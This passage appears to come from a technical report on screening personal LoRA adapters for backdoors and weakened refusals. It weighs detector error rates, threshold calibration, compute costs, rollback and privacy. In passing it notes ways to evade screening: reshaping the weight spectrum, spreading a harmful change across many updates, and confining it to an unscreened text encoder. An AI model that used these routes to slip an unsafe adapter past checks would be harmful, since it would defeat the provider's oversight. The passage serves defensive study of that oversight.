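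**Checks work better together when they fail for different reasons.** If two checks each miss 20% of harmful adapters and their misses are unrelated, only 4% get past both, but as many as 20% can if the same trick defeats both checks. Concentration and entropy come from the same singular values, so using both adds little protection against an attacker who reshapes the spectrum. A weight screen combined with a search of the training data, a short refusal test and a run-time monitor is much harder to defeat, because the attacker has to make the weights, the examples and the behavior all look normal. If an adapter is uploaded without its training data, the provider can't search that data and should require more from the other checks before releasing the adapter.

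## Screening a whole fleet: error rates, costs and follow-up

A provider with a million personal adapters can't investigate each one, so the main use of a weight-only screen would be to choose which ones get a closer look. Suppose 100 of the million have an unsafe change and the screen's recall is 90%. It then flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10, and the number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate:

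| False positive rate | Unsafe adapters flagged | Harmless adapters flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, an investigator has to review 111 harmless adapters for every unsafe one. If each review takes half an hour, checking all the flagged adapters takes about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work for one person. At a rate of 0.01%, it takes less than 100 hours.

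When the unsafe change is common, most flags are correct. If fine-tuning has weakened refusals in 10% of the fleet, the same recall and a 1% false positive rate produce 90,000 correct flags and 9,000 false ones. The provider then has a faulty training recipe to fix, and investigating all 99,000 flagged adapters one at a time would waste effort.

An AUROC that looks excellent can still be too low when unsafe adapters are rare. Suppose the scores of harmless and unsafe adapters follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 has a recall of 83% at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 33% at a rate of 0.01%. Reaching 90% recall at the lower rate requires an AUROC of about 0.9998. Z-PEFT averaged an AUROC of 0.943 on the AG News attacks left out of its training, which corresponds to a recall of about 7% at that rate. These figures are only a rough guide because real scores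 won't follow bell curves exactly, especially at the extremes.

False flags remain a problem even when the attacks are familiar. Pitzalis and colleagues report that Z-PEFT was 97.9% accurate on adapters like those in its training set. They set the threshold so that it produced equal numbers of false alarms and misses. If half of the test adapters were harmless, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 20,000 adapters in a fleet of a million harmless ones.

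### What a small test can support

A detector that makes no mistakes in a test may still have a high false positive rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n harmless adapters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works well when n is more than about 20. Here is what the bound means for the tests without false alarms:

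| Test | Harmless adapters | Upper bound on the false positive rate | False flags in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle, 1.5B model | 4 | 53% | 530,000 |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, each model family | 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| Africa and colleagues, unrelated image adapters | 627 | 0.48% | 4,800 |
| Needed to support 0.01% | 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true rates may be far lower than these bounds, but the tests can't show it. Supporting a bound of 0.01% on the false-alarm rate would take tests on 30,000 harmless adapters with no false alarms, or about 47,000 with one.

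The formula also assumes that the test adapters are a random sample of the fleet. The 50 harmless adapters in each of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' test sets come from only four standard datasets. Testing 30,000 more from the same datasets would be weak evidence of the false positive rate on adapters trained on a million people's emails and shortcuts. The error rates for PEFTGuard, Z-PEFT and the other weight-only detectors were measured on laboratory adapters or, in one case, public ones. None of these detectors has a reported false positive rate for real users' personal adapters or a record of use on a live platform.

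### Setting the threshold from the fleet itself

A provider with a large fleet can set a threshold without labels or an estimate of how common attacks are, because nearly all of its adapters are harmless. If it flags the 200 highest-scoring adapters out of a million, the false positive rate can't exceed about 0.02%, however bad the detector is. The provider can choose the number of flags to match the time its investigators have.

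We still don't know how many of the 100 unsafe adapters are among those 200, and checking a random sample of the unflagged adapters is unlikely to help. Even if the screen missed all 100, a sample of 1,000 would contain at least one of them only about 10% of the time. Random checks are useful for common changes such as weakened refusals, where a sample of 1,000 would include about 100 affected adapters.

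To measure recall on rare changes, the provider has to plant known unsafe adapters in the queue and count how many the screen flags. If it flags 45 out of 50, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%. This estimate applies only to the kinds of attack that the provider planted. The planted adapters should also be trained partly on ordinary users' data, since an adapter trained only on a standard dataset and a backdoor might be easy to flag because it lacks that data, not because of the backdoor.

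The provider needs a separate threshold for each combination of base model, rank and LoRA variant, because the normal size of an update differs so much between them. Lelle's rank-16 threshold, for example, was useless at ranks 8 and 32. If the whole fleet uses one recipe, all million adapters can form a single group, and about 100 of them lie above the 99.99th percentile, which is enough to estimate that percentile fairly well. A group of 1,000 adapters usually has none above it, so the provider can't set such a strict threshold from that group alone.

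### Computing time

Pitzalis and colleagues timed three detectors on a machine with 56 logical processor cores. Z-PEFT took 26.8 minutes to extract measurements before training. Assuming this covers the experiment's 850 training adapters, each took about 1.9 seconds, and a million would take 22 days on one such machine. The work is easy to divide, so 22 machines could finish in a day.

The five-statistic detector's whole training procedure took 1.45 minutes. On the same assumption, that is about 0.1 seconds per adapter, or 28 hours for a million. This speed is of little use because the detector ranked adapters at about chance level in the same experiment. PEFTGuard took 5.4 times as long as Z-PEFT to score the test adapters, which would mean roughly four months for a million. PEFTGuard's input for one rank-256 adapter takes about 4 GiB of memory.

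Most personal adapters would be faster to measure than the ones in this experiment, which had rank 256. Computing Lelle's score for a rank-16 adapter takes less than a second on a single core, even though it uses all 196 changed matrices, so 56 cores could score a million adapters in less than five hours. Reading the files might take longer than the calculation. The median public adapter for an 8-billion-weight model is 160 MiB, so a million files of that size would total 168 TB and take about two days to read at 1 GB per second.

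Generating answers takes much more processor time. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) reports that testing an 8-billion-weight model on 50 math problems took about three minutes on one workstation graphics processor. At that speed, testing a million adapters would take 50,000 processor-hours, or almost six years on one processor. Testing each adapter on 288 harmful requests, as Cao and colleagues did, would take about 288,000 processor-hours, not counting the models that judge the answers. Answering many prompts at once would reduce both figures.

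A short refusal test takes far less compute, because it only measures the probability that an answer starts with a refusal and generates no text. With 30 prompts of 50 tokens each, testing a million adapters of an 8-billion-weight model takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A processor sustaining 400 trillion operations per second would finish in 17 hours. Short prompts and constant switching between adapters would slow it down, but even at a tenth of that speed the test would take only a week. A weight screen therefore doesn't clearly save compute when checking for weakened refusals.

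### From a flag to a decision

A provider that trains its users' adapters could organize the process as follows:

1. **Record the recipe.** Save the rank, scaling rule, LoRA variant, changed matrices, optimizer, learning rate, number of steps and random seed, along with the version that training started from. Also save a hash of the base model, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Aharon and colleagues compute theirs from the configuration file and the first three weight files.
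2. **Screen the weights.** Compare each adapter with others in its group and flag as many as the investigators can handle. Label any adapter that the screen doesn't cover "not screened".
3. **Interpret the flagged adapters.** Start with methods that need little computing, such as decoding weight directions, and save crosscoders and trained describers for the few cases that remain unclear.
4. **Test the behavior and decide.** Use the clues from the previous step to write specific tests. Then release the adapter, repair it, retrain it without the suspicious data or roll it back.

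The hash is useful because a quick behavioral check can miss a wrong base model. Aharon and colleagues examined an adapter made for Llama 3 that users could easily apply to Llama 3.1. On ten short prompts, it changed the model's next-token predictions by no more than legitimate adapters did. But when they merged it with four other adapters, accuracy on math problems fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. (Its update was also nearly three times as large as any of the others, which may explain part of the drop.)

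Rolling back means returning the user to the last version that passed, or to the base model if there isn't one. Adapters are small, so the provider can keep several old versions. If a rollback turns out to be a mistake, the user loses only some recent personalization. The provider could even roll back every flagged adapter before investigating. With a 1% false positive rate, this makes sense only if leaving one unsafe adapter in use is more than 111 times as bad as one needless rollback. With a 0.01% rate, leaving the unsafe adapter in use only has to be about as bad as a needless rollback.

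Someone who didn't train the adapter has fewer options. According to *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), organizations that reuse fine-tuned models with incomplete training records must choose whether to deploy, block or patch them. One possible patch is *CSULoRA* (2026), which compares an adapter's update with the directions in which safety training moved the base model, then shrinks parts of the update accordingly. After harmful fine-tuning, it substantially reduced attack success rates and preserved most of the benefit of training. But the paper acknowledges that those directions may be noisy, incomplete or mixed with unrelated learning, and Ponkshe and colleagues found no distinct safety subspace in the models they studied. A patched adapter therefore needs the same behavioral tests as a new one.

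False alarms also intrude on people's privacy. At a false positive rate of 1%, the provider would inspect the private adapters of 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong in order to find 90 unsafe ones. The provider can reduce this intrusion by running fixed tests automatically and letting an employee see an adapter's decoded words only after the adapter fails a test, but this will leave some backdoors unexplained.

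The screen can also reveal private information, even without access to users' messages. Africa and colleagues' classifier can identify what an image adapter depicts, and a similar classifier for personal adapters might reveal a user's illness or religion. The provider should train the screen only for specific safety problems, delete the measurements of adapters that pass, and calibrate thresholds with group statistics that don't identify anyone.

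### Comparing an adapter with the user's previous version

Comparing a new adapter with the same user's earlier ones may work better than comparing it with the rest of the fleet. Suppose most users' adapters have norms between 0.6 and 1.8, and one user's last four versions had norms of 1.00, 1.02, 0.99 and 1.01. A new version with a norm of 1.20 would be ordinary for the fleet but very unusual for that user.

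The provider can also measure the change between the two versions directly. With the scaling factor included in B, it equals

ΔW_new − ΔW_old = B_new A_new − B_old A_old

This difference is also a product of two thin matrices. The first is B_new and −B_old placed side by side, and the second is A_new stacked on top of A_old. The difference has rank at most 2r, so the QR shortcut still works, with a 32 by 32 core for two rank-16 adapters.

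The difference between two versions of an adapter is easiest to interpret if the new version continued training from the old one, because the difference then reflects only the latest training. If the provider retrained the adapter from scratch with a new random seed, much of the difference may come from the seed.

This comparison is a suggestion, and its error rates have not been measured. It can't help with a user's first adapter, and someone could evade it by spreading a harmful change over many updates. Comparing each new version with an old trusted one as well as the latest would make that harder. Frequent updates also produce more false alarms. If a million users get a new version every week, a false positive rate of 0.01% per version produces about 5,200 false flags a year. Some of these will occur because a user has just changed jobs or moved to another country.

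### Recalibrating after a base-model update

A new base model makes the old thresholds unreliable and usually means retraining every adapter. The detector also needs new labeled adapters, but these don't take very long to make. Goel and colleagues needed 42 seconds per adapter for an 8-billion-weight model, so a set of 500 would take about six hours on one processor.

The provider also has to recheck which layers to read. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' tests at rank 16, a combined score for separating harmless from poisoned adapters was 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21. The most useful layers may be elsewhere in a new model with a different number of layers.

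A safe order is to train the labeled adapters on the new base model first, then retrain a random sample of perhaps 30,000 users' adapters and use their scores to set a provisional threshold. The provider can measure recall with planted adapters before moving the remaining users. Each user's version history starts again, because the old and new ΔW are changes to different weights and the provider can't subtract one from the other. The provider can still compare behavior across the update. If the old adapted model refused 29 of 30 test requests and the new one refuses 20, the provider should find out whether the adapter or the new base model is responsible.

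A change to the training recipe also requires recalibration, even if the base model stays the same, because a new optimizer or learning rate could shift scores across the whole fleet. If the share of adapters above a fixed threshold suddenly rises from 0.02% to 0.5%, a changed recipe is a much more likely cause than thousands of simultaneous attacks.

### Why public hubs are harder to screen

A public hub has few of the advantages of a uniform fleet. In Africa and colleagues' survey of 63,288 public image adapters, 69% of those with a known base-model family were for FLUX, 18.5% were for SDXL and 4% were for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The rest belonged to at least five other families. Even these families are broad, since FLUX includes several versions.

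The survey includes only about 2,500 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Testing all of them without a false alarm would support a false positive rate of 0.12%, but not 0.01%. The survey includes about 42,700 adapters for FLUX, but if 47% of them have rank 16, as in the whole survey, the largest group of FLUX adapters with the same rank has only about 20,000. Dividing that group further by version, training method and changed matrices would leave many groups too small for a strict threshold.

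The hub can't look up most of the missing settings either. For 45% of the adapters, the training software recorded only the base model, a step or epoch count and one trigger word. About half of the 13,224 adapters with detailed records also changed the text encoder, the part of an image generator that processes the prompt. Africa and colleagues didn't test their method on text encoders, so an adapter whose only harmful change is in the text encoder could pass the screening.

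Language adapters have similar problems. Aharon and colleagues searched Hugging Face for adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 and picked 40 at random for each. Only 6 of the 80 were made for the right version and changed the weights by more than a negligible amount. Many of the others would work with the version they were made for, but a user relying on the search results could easily load the wrong one. Of the 62 adapters that loaded, 11 changed almost nothing. A hub should leave such adapters out when it measures false positives, because they are harmless and very easy to classify, and would make the detector look better than it is.

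According to Africa and colleagues, public platforms usually moderate adapters using descriptions, tags, user reports and generated outputs. Screening the weights would add evidence that doesn't depend on what the uploader wrote. A platform could withhold a flagged adapter and ask for its training data, but it can't roll users back to a trusted version.

### Weights first or behavior first?

The best argument for screening weights first is that even a mediocre detector can do far better than choosing adapters at random. In the bell-curve example, the detector with an AUROC of 0.943 flags 107 adapters, of which about 7 are unsafe, while a random 107 would contain 0.01 unsafe adapters on average. Adapters from harmless users with unusual habits could quite possibly fill the top of the ranking and shrink this advantage, but it would have to shrink several hundredfold to disappear.

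A weight screen can also make a slower test practical. With a 1% false positive rate, the screen flags about 10,100 of the million adapters. Running a three-minute behavioral test on only those takes about 500 processor-hours instead of 50,000. If that test also has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the screen's, it flags 81 unsafe adapters and about 100 harmless ones. The combined recall is therefore 81%, lower than that of either check alone.

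Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues add that a hub may have to assess adapters before it allows anyone to run them. Weights can also reveal backdoors that a behavioral test misses. On Lelle's 1.5-billion-weight model, when the test phrases didn't resemble the trigger, six poisoned adapters each went undetected by at least one of the two behavioral scores, but the weight score caught all six.

The same study also gives the best argument for testing behavior first. On a 7-billion-weight model, the best single weight statistic caught only 9 of 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold with no false positives, while the behavioral threshold from the smaller model still worked without adjustment. A failed behavioral test is also more useful than a high weight score because it shows the investigator what the adapter does wrong.

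Whether to check weights or behavior first depends on the type of unsafe change. For weakened refusals, a provider should start with behavior, since a short refusal test takes about as much computing as a weight screen and measures the problem directly. For backdoors with unknown triggers, ranking adapters by their weights makes more sense, because there is no obvious prompt to try and picking adapters at random would find almost none of the backdoors. The provider should then investigate the top few hundred adapters and use planted backdoors to test whether the ranking works on its own fleet.
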